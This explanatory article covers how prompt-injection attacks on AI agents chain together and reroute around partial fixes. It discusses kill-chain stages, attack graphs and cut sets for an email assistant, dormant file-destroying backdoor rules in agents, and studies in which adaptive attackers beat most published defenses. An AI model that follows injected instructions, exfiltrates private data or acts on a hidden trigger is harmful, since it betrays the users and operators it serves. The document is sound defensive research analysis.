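# Attack chain rerouting after partial mitigation in AI agents

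## What is an attack chain against an AI agent, and what does rerouting mean?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are software functions for jobs such as reading email, opening web pages or running commands. An attack on an agent usually takes several steps, which together form an attack chain. The attacker gets some text in front of the model, the model acts on it, and the harm comes some steps later. A fix tends to block one step of the chain. The attacker may then be stuck, or may reroute, which means reaching the same goal another way.

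### How an agent takes orders from a stranger

Suppose an email assistant can read its user's inbox and the office's shared files, and can open links. The user asks it to summarize this week's mail about the office move.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that runs next. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch background documents and reason in writing about what to do. Then it writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to use, such as an inbox search for the words "office move". Ordinary software executes the call, and the result goes into the model's context, the running text it works from. The loop repeats until the summary is ready.

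That context makes the agent vulnerable because it mixes trusted and untrusted text. A conventional program receives different kinds of input through separate channels, but an agent keeps the system prompt, the user's request and everything its tools return in one stretch of text, with only textual markers between them. The developer and the user are trusted, but the tool results can include email from anyone who writes to the office.

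Suppose one of the emails about the move contains a sentence asking the assistant to end its summary with a pancake recipe. If the summary includes a recipe, the assistant has fallen for an indirect prompt injection, meaning that it followed instructions hidden in content it read as if its user had given them. (In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model.) The recipe is harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to request something harmful.

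Web developers have mostly solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. They use parameterized queries, which make it impossible for the database to read a visitor's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model does not internally separate "data" from "instructions" and only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability, and advises developers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections, reports that this had become the common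 view by October 2026 and that the field now tries to contain the problem because it does not expect to solve it.

If the first step of the chain stays open, fixes have to go somewhere further along, and most of them will be incomplete.

### Why theft takes a chain

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an injection: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

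The email assistant has all three. Its inbox and shared files hold private data. The inbox also contains untrusted content, since anyone with the email address can write to it. The link-opening tool is an exfiltration channel, meaning any way for data to leave the system and reach the attacker, because a web address can contain text and whoever runs a website sees the full address each visitor requests.

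The theft requires four steps in order: the attacker's text arrives, the model follows it, the model reads something private, and something sends that data outside. Removing a capability altogether stops the theft, but each capability covers a whole class of things. Willison describes the ways a tool can communicate outward as "almost limitless", including requests to another service, loading an image, and links that the user clicks. He also lists fourteen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers reported this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the exfiltration channel, which leaves the model as likely as before to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

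The trifecta is also only about theft. An injected instruction to delete next week's appointments needs no private data and no way out.

A public contest gives some evidence of how hard it is to get through every step. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, built a simulated email assistant and invited people to attack it by sending it email. To win, an entrant had to make the assistant send an email that the user had never asked for, with the right recipient and content. In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, entrants made about 371,000 submissions.

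| Step | Submissions that got this far | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant submits an email | 371,000 | |
| Assistant retrieves it | 362,000 | 98% |
| Defenses fail to flag it | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant calls its sending tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Recipient is correct | 6,100 | 85% |
| Content is correct | 3,000 | 49% |

Under 1% of submissions therefore succeeded. Submissions that evaded the defenses were also less likely to make the assistant call the tool, because text subtle enough to get past a detector was often too subtle to influence the model. The assistant called the tool in 4% of these cases, compared with about 19% (34,000 of 183,000) of the cases the defenses flagged.

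The 1% counts individual attempts, and it understates the risk because entrants could retry without penalty. In one scenario, the assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had to be tricked into sending an email that also revealed a figure from another message. There, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier, and about 17% beat all the defenses combined. Both models in the contest are long out of date, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between the success rate per attempt and the share of teams that eventually succeeded.

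### The seven stages

The term "kill chain" came into computer security from military targeting. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) adapted it to conventional networks in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They worked at the arms maker Lockheed Martin, whose response team had tracked intrusions from 2004 to 2010. They argue that an intruder must complete every stage, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain". This is true of a single attempt, but they also expect intruders to adjust after each failure. In their illustration, defenders block the delivery of an attack in December and discover a previously unknown exploit inside it. In March the same adversary returns with the same exploit, in new packaging and from new servers, and gets around the defenses that had worked before, but another mitigation stops the attack. Against a persistent intruder, they rely on defenders covering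 many stages, so that each new attempt takes more work because more of the attack has to be rebuilt.

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapted the model to applications that run on language models. "Promptware" is their word for text, images or audio that make such an application behave like malware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access. The attacker's instructions enter the model's context, for instance in an email that the assistant reads.
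2. Privilege escalation. The instructions get the model to do something that its training or its developer told it to refuse. This is what people usually call jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance. The injected text has the model take stock of the files, tools and other agents within its reach. Conventional intruders do this before they break in; here it happens afterwards.
4. Persistence. The instructions outlast the session, either in a document that the agent will retrieve again or in the product's long-term memory.
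5. Command and control. The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker, who can change the aim of the attack while it runs. This stage needs persistence first.
6. Lateral movement. The attack spreads to other agents, applications, devices or users.
7. Actions on objective. The harm itself: stolen data, a fraudulent payment, a device switched on, or code of the attacker's choosing run on the machine.

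The paper notes that real attacks skip and merge stages. It reviews 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 covered four or more stages, and none covered more than five. Lateral movement appeared in none of the 3 cases from 2023, 3 of the 12 from 2024, and 8 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026.

The paper then sorts published mitigations by the stage they address. Most of the attention has gone to initial access and privilege escalation. The paper lists three classes of mitigation for lateral movement, three for command and control, and none for reconnaissance. The last stage has seven, including user confirmation, sandboxes (restricted environments that limit what an agent can reach) and monitoring of the agent's behavior. The main gap is therefore in the middle of the chain, although the number of classes is a poor measure of how strong the mitigations are.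 Most of those in the survey only make an attack less likely, and the paper reports that all the mechanisms that actually prevent something also greatly reduce what the user can do with the agent.

The same group's essay for the policy site Lawfare, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), advises defenders to assume that initial access will succeed and to break the chain later. This advice follows from the points above about injection, but it directs defenders towards several stages for which researchers have so far offered them the least help.

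### Partial mitigation and three ways around it

A partial mitigation is a fix or defense that blocks some routes to a goal but not all of them. One example is Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI released in June 2026. *OpenAI Help* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the setting limits outgoing network requests to help prevent "the final stage of data exfiltration". It does not keep injected text out of what ChatGPT reads, and such text can still make an answer wrong. Whether the mitigation is partial therefore depends on the attacker's goal. The setting targets a step that data theft requires, but it does not hinder an attacker who wants to mislead the user. Willison likes the design because it relies on fixed rules rather than a second model that could itself be fooled, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings offer no robust protection against a determined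 data thief.

Routes around a partial mitigation come in three kinds, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest is a new wording of the blocked step. Say the office installs a filter that deletes any email containing a certain suspicious phrase, and the stranger writes the same request in other words. Nothing else in the chain changes. David C warns against such lists of forbidden content because an attacker can rephrase without limit. Damianakis and Psounis put a figure on it. A text of $k$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ can take $|V|^k$ forms, so with 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 there are

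$$|V|^k = (10^5)^{50} = 10^{250}$$

possible texts. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and the authors argue that effective injections follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies. That leaves some hope for a defense aimed at the strategy. A defense aimed at particular words has very little, since an attacker can change topic, channel and much of the wording while the underlying construction stays the same.

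An attacker may also reach the same flaw through a second code path, which is a different way through the program's instructions. For example, the assistant's developers might add a check on every link it opens from an email, while a different part of the program opens links from shared files without that check. The assistant can then still open an unchecked address, which is the flaw they meant to fix. This attack doesn't rely on clever wording, and a better filter would not help. The developers need an invariant, a security property that holds whichever path the program takes, and one place to enforce it.

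The third possibility is that the attacker uses a different channel or stage. If the developers remove link-opening altogether, the attacker may find another way to make the assistant send data out. The attacker can also put the instruction in a shared file instead of an email, or add a stage by storing it in the assistant's memory for later use. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, two successive data leaks in ChatGPT, are the best-known pair of this type. To repair this kind of weakness, developers first list everything that can bring text in or take data out. In *SoK*, a survey of the ways into agent systems, Dehghantanha (2026) draws such a list as a network of causes, with branches from content the attacker controls to each unsafe action, and marks the links that a defense could cut. Security engineers call this kind of diagram an attack graph.

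A second code path and a different channel can be hard to tell apart. A workable test is whether the original check would have stopped the new attack if the developers had applied it everywhere it belonged. If so, they missed a code path.

### Possible, demonstrated, used

People who write about incomplete fixes often conflate three claims: that another route exists, that a researcher found it and showed it works, and, the strongest, that real attackers moved to it after being blocked.

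Conventional security routinely makes a similar distinction between demonstrated exploits and real attacks. CVSS, the standard scoring system for the severity of software flaws, has a field that records how far exploitation has progressed. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* lists the field's values in version 4 as "unreported", "PoC" (proof of concept, a working demonstration) and "attacked". CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that federal agencies must patch because attackers are using them. SecurityWeek reports that a real attempt to exploit a flaw qualifies it for the list even if the attempt fails, but demonstrations and exploit research do not.

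Criminals may use far fewer attacks than researchers demonstrate. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive behind the list, cites a study of data going back to 2019 in which attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. That figure is old and covers ordinary software, so it doesn't give a rate for agents, but it does show why a working demonstration is poor evidence of what criminals do. The thirty-six cases that Brodt and colleagues collected are mostly the work of security researchers, so the growth from two or three stages to four or five mainly shows what skilled people can build.

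Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 real injections, and a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But a count of attacks cannot establish rerouting, because someone who uses the second route may never have tried the first. Showing that a fix displaced an attack would require observing the same attacker, or at least the same campaign, on the old route before the fix and on the new one after it.

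## How can a map of attack routes show what a fix leaves open?

An attack graph shows the steps open to an attacker and what each step needs. A route is a complete path through the graph to the attacker's goal. To find out what a fix leaves open, an engineer deletes the steps that the fix blocks and checks whether any routes remain.

Security teams used to draw these diagrams by hand. Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* reproduces a wall-sized one drawn by a red team (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf) at Sandia National Laboratories. Jha, Sheyner and Wing considered hand drawing impractical beyond about a hundred nodes, and in their 2002 paper *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* they used software instead. The software stores a set of facts about the network, such as "this machine runs a database", and a list of attacker actions, each with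 the facts it needs and the facts it changes. It searches every state the network can get into and keeps the sequences of actions that end in the attacker's goal.

The paper's small example has two machines behind a firewall, an alarm system that notices some attacks, and an intruder who has four kinds of action and wants full control of the machine with the database. If the defender removes one of the four, an exploit against a login service, the intruder can still take over the machine but can no longer avoid setting off the alarm. If the defender removes any one of the other three, the intruder has no route left, a difference that a list of patches would barely show.

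### AND and OR

A useful graph has to distinguish steps that are all required from options that can replace each other. Stealing data through the email assistant takes every step of the chain, but at the last step the data could leave through either a link or an image.

*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) uses two kinds of node. An AND node is a step that needs every condition attached to it, so a defender can block it by removing one condition. An OR node is a fact, such as "the attacker can change files on the file server", that any one of several steps can make true, so the defender has to block all of those steps.

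In one example, an attacker breaks into a company's web server, alters programs on its file server, and waits for an employee to run one. The attacker can alter the programs through either a flaw in the file server's software or loose sharing settings. If the company patches the file server, the attacker can still use the sharing settings. Patching the web server blocks both methods, because both require breaking into it first.

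*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) introduced the program that works this out. A scanner on each machine reports the machine's configuration and known software flaws. Other inputs describe which machines can connect to each other, who the users are and what access they should have. MulVAL stores all this as facts in Datalog, a simple logic language, and adds general rules about attacks. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if they can reach a program on it over the network and that program has a flaw that lets a remote attacker take over its privileges. MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions as new facts, and repeats until there are no new conclusions. The 2006 version logs each successful use of a rule. Each log entry becomes an AND node, and its conclusion becomes an OR node that other entries may also lead to.

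This was much faster than searching every state. When Ou and colleagues ran the earlier tool on a network of ten machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million links. Each node in that graph describes the whole network at one moment, so $n$ true-or-false facts can produce up to $2^n$ nodes. A MulVAL node holds a single fact, so the graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines. A desktop computer of the time could handle a network of a thousand machines.

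Compact graphs like these usually rest on the assumption that attackers keep whatever they have gained. That is reasonable for a stolen password but less so for an agent, whose context may empty when the session ends. A map of an agent should therefore have separate nodes for "the attacker's text is in this session" and "the attacker's text is in long-term memory".

### Eighteen routes through an email assistant

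Suppose the office's email assistant can now also send messages. A stranger's text can enter in three ways: through an email, a shared file, or a web page that the assistant opens. Private data sits in two places, the inbox and the shared files. The data can exit in three ways: the assistant can open a link, send an email, or put an image in its summary that the user's mail program fetches from an outside website. Any entry can be combined with any data source and any exit, which makes 18 routes.

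| Fix | Entries × data sources × exits | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 2 × 3 | 18 |
| Block one exit | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| Block one exit and one entry | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |
| Block two exits | 3 × 2 × 1 | 6 |
| Put one gate in front of every exit and refuse the theft there | 3 × 2 × 0 | 0 |

Blocking one exit and one entry removes ten of the eighteen routes, or 56%, but an attacker needs only one of the remaining eight. Counting routes helps find those that are still open, but it is a poor measure of safety.

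The gate does better because it adds one condition to the graph that all three alternatives now depend on. Security engineers call such a gate a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. The zero in the table holds only if the policy is right and every outgoing action passes through the gate. The image is easy to miss because the assistant never calls a tool to fetch it. If the gate checks only tool calls, the image exit stays open and the office has six routes again.

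### Cut sets

A cut set is a set of steps or conditions whose removal blocks every route. To find the assistant's cut sets, it helps to write the theft as a formula, in which $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or":

$$\text{theft} = (E_1 \lor E_2 \lor E_3) \land F \land (D_1 \lor D_2) \land (X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3)$$

The letters $E$, $D$ and $X$ stand for the entries, data sources and exits, and $F$ is the condition that the model follows the injected text. Making any one of these four parts false stops the theft. There are therefore four cut sets: all three entries, $F$ alone, both data sources, and all three exits. Each is minimal, so a defender who omits any member leaves a route open.

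The smallest cut set is $F$, which has one member, but nobody knows how to guarantee it. The next smallest removes the assistant's access to the inbox and the shared files, which would leave it with nothing to summarize. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a cut set. A defender would do better to weight each condition by how hard it is to block and how much function is lost by blocking it, then look for the cut set with the lowest total weight.

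In a simple graph, where every fix removes exactly one link, a computer can quickly find the cheapest cut. The method treats each link as a water pipe whose width is the price of removing that link. It sends water from the attacker's starting point to the goal along one route after another until no more will fit, and the full pipes then show where to cut. This works because the greatest possible flow always equals the total width of the narrowest cut. Computing time grows only moderately with the size of the graph, and the method is fast enough that researchers have begun to compute such cuts while an agent runs.

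Real fixes usually remove more than one part of the map at once. If the office takes away the assistant's access to the inbox, it removes both an entry and a data source, leaving 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 routes. Jha and colleagues allow for this by letting one attacker action label many links, so that a fix removes the action wherever it appears. The defender then needs the smallest set of actions that includes at least one from every route. They prove that this is equivalent to the hitting set problem, which is to choose as few members as possible from a collection of groups so that every group contains a chosen one.

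The problem is NP-hard, as the group's earlier paper *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* showed, so no known method is fast in every case. Trying every combination works for a handful of fixes, but 30 possible fixes have $2^{30}$ combinations, over a billion.

Jha and colleagues offer a shortcut, which is to keep choosing the action that appears on the most remaining routes. It can go wrong. Suppose there are six routes, fix A blocks routes 1 to 3, fix B blocks 4 to 6, and fix C blocks 2 to 5. The shortcut picks C because it blocks four routes, and then still needs A for route 1 and B for route 6. That makes three fixes where A and B would have been enough. The error has a known limit, though. If the most common action appears on $d$ routes, each using a different set of actions, the shortcut needs at most

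$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d}$$

times as many fixes as the best answer, or about 2.08 times for $d = 4$.

Checking a chosen set of fixes is easier than finding the best set. The check deletes the links that the fixes remove and tests whether the attacker's goal is still reachable, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. A vendor about to announce a fix only needs to run this check, provided it has a graph.

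### What the next route costs

Routes also differ in how much work they take. Suppose an attacker has three separate routes that take 2, 3 and 8 hours, and will use the quickest one available. Blocking the 2-hour route leaves the 3-hour one, so the fix adds one hour to the attack. Blocking the 3-hour route as well leaves only the 8-hour one, so the two fixes add six hours in total.

Operations researchers call this kind of problem shortest-path interdiction. The defender can block a limited number of links and picks them to make the attacker's best remaining route as difficult as possible. When routes share links, choosing the best links to block is also NP-hard.

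In the example, blocking only the 3-hour route adds nothing, since the attacker was going to use the 2-hour one anyway, and blocking only the 2-hour route adds one hour. A team that tested each fix separately might reasonably drop both, although together they add six hours. If the two shorter routes leave through the same exit, a single fix there also adds six hours.

The hours would have to come from an estimate of the attacker's effort. Jha and colleagues mention an older proposal by Dacier, for conventional networks, to measure security as the average effort an intruder needs. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build attack graphs from the logs of an AI that tests systems for weaknesses. Its effort score combines how far apart the steps are in the log, how many tokens they used and how much money they cost. These figures describe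 one automated tester's work, and criminals' effort may differ. Effort also depends on whether the attacker already knows the route. Someone might need eight hours to find it but only a few minutes to repeat it against the next office, and once it is published, other attackers can skip the eight hours of discovery.

### Mapping agents

In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to applications in which several agents pass work to one another. They added facts recording which agent takes the user's request, which agents exchange data, which can reach the internet, which model each one runs on, and which lack a safeguard. They found no standard catalogue of flaws in language models, so they started one, with 44 entries covering 37 model versions.

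ATAG was tried on two applications, with GPT-4o-mini behind every agent. In a trip planner, three agents in a row pick out the details of the request, research the destination and write the itinerary. The attacker wants to get a false recommendation into the itinerary, and the graph is a single line of three steps. In an email responder, one agent directs four others that fetch, categorize, prioritize and answer messages. The attacker wants data from the inbox, and the graph has branches that include an intermediate goal of getting an agent to disclose its own instructions.

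ATAG treats a safeguard as either missing or present, which is a serious weakness for judging partial fixes. In both applications, the injection step requires that the first agent has no input filter, so adding one removes that step and every route on the map. But filters for natural language let some attacks through, and ATAG would still count a filter that missed half of them, as the defenses in the LLMail-Inject contest did, as blocking every route.

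ATAG's route ranking has a related problem. It multiplies the risk scores of conditions that must all hold and takes the highest score among alternatives. Multiplying success rates is accurate only if the steps succeed independently, and in LLMail-Inject they did not. Multiplying the rates suggests that nearly 6% of the retrieved emails both got past the defenses and made the assistant call its sending tool, but the actual figure was 2%.

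Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured all the attacks they had demonstrated. Because they wrote its rules to describe those attacks, this shows that ATAG can represent them, but it is weak evidence that ATAG would find a route they had not thought of. They did not use the graphs to compare fixes, and they leave automated mitigation to future work.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, does derive cut sets, for a much larger attack. Many agents carry a hidden rule to destroy files, which lies dormant until a later message sets them off. Matsuoka found no public record of an incident that went through the whole sequence. Six conditions, together called $C$, are common to every route: the rule is present, it survives until needed, something triggers it, the agent has the authority to act, valuable targets are within its reach,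 and recovery fails. The routes differ in how the attack gets to a large number of agents:

$$\text{attack} = C \land \big[(R_I \land R_T) \lor (R_S \land R_T) \lor R_P\big]$$

In the first route, the rule ships inside a widely used model or extension ($R_I$) and someone broadcasts the trigger ($R_T$). In the second, the attacker plants the rule after release, for instance in shared memory ($R_S$), and again broadcasts the trigger. In the third, infected agents pass the attack to their peers ($R_P$).

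Each of the six common conditions is a cut set by itself, meaning that blocking any one of them stops every route. A defender who cannot block any of them can instead block both the broadcast and the spread between peers. Blocking only the broadcast stops two routes but leaves the spread between peers open. The other option is to block the tampered releases, the later planting and the spread between peers.

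| Cut set | What the defender would do | Can fixed rules enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's presence, its survival, or its trigger (any one) | Detect a hidden rule, trace where it came from, or recognize its trigger | Not reliably |
| The agent's authority | Check actions in a gate outside the model | Yes |
| Targets within reach | Protect the targets independently of the agent | Yes |
| Failed recovery | Keep protected offline backups | Yes, though the first deletions still happen |
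| Broadcast and peer spread | Isolate the channels that carry triggers, and the agents from one another | Yes |
| Releases, later planting and peer spread | Verify releases, control writes to memory, isolate agents | Yes |

The cut sets in the top row are mathematically as good as any, but they are hard to enforce because blocking them requires a judgment about meaning or origin. A trigger might be an ordinary phrase, a combination of topics, a date or something that builds up over several turns, and no one can test all the possibilities. An authorization gate can refuse the deletion without recognizing the trigger. Matsuoka adds that the gate has to be outside the model. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets won't stop an attacker who has already changed how the model behaves.

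Some of the "yes" entries look optimistic. A signature on a release shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the model learned in training, so the bottom row also depends on trusting the publisher. Every "yes" assumes that the control covers all relevant actions and that the graph includes every bypass. Matsuoka ran no attacks to check these assumptions, but the paper proposes a test in which engineers use an external barrier to block one capability completely, and adaptive models try to rebuild it by combining other tools.

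### Routes nobody drew

Jha and colleagues prove that their graphs include every possible attack route, but only within the network model given to the software. A cut set has the same limit, because it blocks only the routes in the graph.

A map can omit a whole class of routes. The 2005 version of MulVAL had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter data, because the vulnerability database it relied on did not record precisely what information was at risk. Ou and colleagues considered this acceptable because 84% of known flaws fell into the categories they did model. The same omission would be a poor choice for agents, since so many of the published attacks aim to steal data. Generating the map automatically does not remove the problem. In five exercises, the graphs that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues generated matched 70–90% of the nodes in experts' graphs, and the experts may have missed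 some nodes too.

The trip planner has a gap of this kind. Every route on ATAG's map begins with the user's request, so a perfect filter on requests would remove every route from the map. But the research agent also reads web pages, which can contain injections regardless of the user's request. Web pages are the usual entry point for indirect prompt injection, and the filter would leave them open.

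The same thing could happen at the office if the assistant can also send calendar invitations and nobody drew that exit. Once the developers block the other three exits, the map shows zero routes, but the true number is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. A gate helps only if the invitations pass through it too. One partial remedy is to add pessimistic assumptions to the map. MulVAL, for example, can show an administrator what an attacker could do if some program had a flaw nobody has reported yet. The equivalent for an agent is to assume that the model follows the injected text and check what an attacker can still reach.

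A forgotten exit is a specific gap that a careful engineer might find. Wording is harder to cover because an attacker can phrase the same step in so many ways. Suppose that each of the three entry points has 100 wordings that would work. Counting each wording separately, there are 3 × 100 × 2 × 3 = 1,800 routes. A filter that catches 99 of the 100 wordings at each entry point cuts these to 18, a 99% reduction, but all 18 of the original routes are still open because one wording still works at each entry point.

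For this reason, a filter should not remove a node from the map. The sensible node is "a stranger's text reaches the model", and it stays there until something blocks every wording. A gate at the exits is less exposed to the problem because it can check where data is going instead of how someone phrased the request, and an office can write down the destinations it permits. (If an attacker can read one of the permitted destinations, that exit is still open.)

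A filter can make a route harder to use. How much harder depends on how long an attacker needs to find a wording that gets through. An attack graph can't show that time, so measuring it takes an experiment in which someone who knows how the filter works tries to beat it.

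## Do defenses against injected text hold when the attacker adapts?

Many defenses against injection act on the text an agent reads or on the model that reads it. A prompting defense adds wording around the untrusted text, such as a reminder to ignore commands inside it. Adversarial training exposes the model to many injections and rewards it for continuing the user's task. A detector is a separate program, usually a small language model, that scans incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection.

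All of these defenses target only $F$, the condition in the office's attack graph that the model follows the injected text. They don't change the tools or the exits, so an attacker who finds wording that gets past them can use the rest of the route unchanged.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs the defended agent on a fixed list of injections, usually written before the defense existed. It measures the attack success rate, here the share of test cases in which the agent follows the injected instructions. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but a defense can do well on them by only recognizing phrases on the list. For example, if the office's filter deletes any email containing a certain phrase, and every email on the list contains it, the attack success rate is 0%.

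In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts to the defense. The term covers two kinds of adjustment, which *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. Some attackers know in advance how the defense works and write their text to get past it. Others revise their text after seeing the result of each attempt.

Attack success rates are usually much higher in adaptive tests than in static ones, but adaptive attackers also tend to work harder, so the increase alone doesn't show that adapting to the defense helped. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, using 100 test cases, half of them direct harms such as an unauthorized payment and half data thefts. Their attacker had full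 access to the agent and the defense, and used an optimization program to add text to each injection until the model complied.

Every defense ended up with a success rate above 50%. But plain injections had succeeded in only 9% of cases against the Llama agent when it had no defense at all, so much of the rise there must come from a stronger attack. For two of the defenses, Zhan and colleagues also compared text optimized with no defense in mind against text optimized to beat that defense:

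| Defense | Agent | Optimized with no defense in mind | Optimized against this defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks text resembling gibberish | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing of all incoming text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Attacks that took the defense into account succeeded 26 to 52 percentage points more often. Both models are old and weak, and criminals seldom have this kind of access to a commercial agent, so the differences between the success rates in the table matter more than the rates themselves.

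### Twelve defenses and a determined attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using whichever method they thought most likely to work against each.

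All their methods follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to propose more. The study ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal values to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work.
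- Search methods have a language model produce variations on the most successful texts so far.
- Human red-teaming relies on people, in this case over 500 participants in an online contest.

Ten of the defenses deal with prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, deal with jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

| Type | Defense | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
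| Prompting | Spotlighting (markers separate trusted from untrusted text) | Above 95% |
| | Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) | Above 95% |
| | RPO (adds a prompt optimized to prevent harmful answers) | 96–98% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
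| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by these numbers because they tested each one on the benchmark its developers had used.

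The secret checks depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the untrusted text probably caused them. The search program reached a 76% success rate without any information about this check, because some of the texts it found happened to work only in the first run. Knowing the design raised the rate to 95%, so keeping it secret gave only a little protection.

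People did better than the programs. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, every scenario was broken by at least one contestant, while the search program broke 69%. Contestants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompting defenses and the kinds that worked without them. An attacker facing one of these defenses therefore didn't need another route or even a new type of injection. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

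The study deliberately gave its attackers a lot of computing power, to test whether anyone could break a defense, however much work that took. This is the normal standard in cryptography, where a code counts as broken if it can be broken with a day's computing. It is stricter than an office needs if its attackers won't spend a day on the attack.

### Attackers with less to spend

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that puts the attacker in a position closer to that of an ordinary criminal. The attacker had no access to the target model and no information about which defense was running, and could only count how often an injection succeeded. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the scores of earlier attempts to guess what kind of defense was in place, then wrote a new version of the injection. It had six tries for each combination of entry point and goal.

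With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 28.0% against the detector PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. Against DataFilter, which tries to remove injected instructions from the text, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

These rates are far above the static ones, but the same attacker reached 52.4% when the agent had no defense. By that comparison, PIGuard stopped a little under half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, Protect AI about 70%, and DataFilter over a third. The rates for PIGuard and Protect AI are also well below those that Nasr and colleagues found for the same detectors. Some of the gap may come from differences in the agents and test cases, but Nasr and colleagues also let the attacker see the detector's confidence score and allowed far more tries. A detector's success rate therefore depends on the attacker's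 effort.

Ma and colleagues also found that the two detectors, PIGuard and Protect AI, reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless content that the agent needed.

A low success rate for static injections may have nothing to do with the defense. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, followed static injections in only 0.3% of cases with no defense installed, so any defense added to it would have looked highly effective.

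Attack success also depended on what the user had asked for. Some requests specify the whole action, such as changing an address to one given in the message, while others leave it open, such as doing whatever is on a to-do list at some web address. *AutoDojo*'s attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of cases with fully specified requests and 54.2% of cases with open ones. A detector looks for text that reads like an instruction, but when the user has told the agent to take its tasks from a file, an attacker can write something that resembles an ordinary entry, leaving the detector few signs of an attack.

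Four of the ten defenses in the study restrict what the agent can do instead of judging the text, and these generally did better. Progent, one of the four, had a rate of 7.7% on the same agent.

### Learning from failed attempts

Stronger models resist a first attempt quite well. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios. Each of the 945 contests lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender started each one with no memory of the others, as an email assistant might with each new message.

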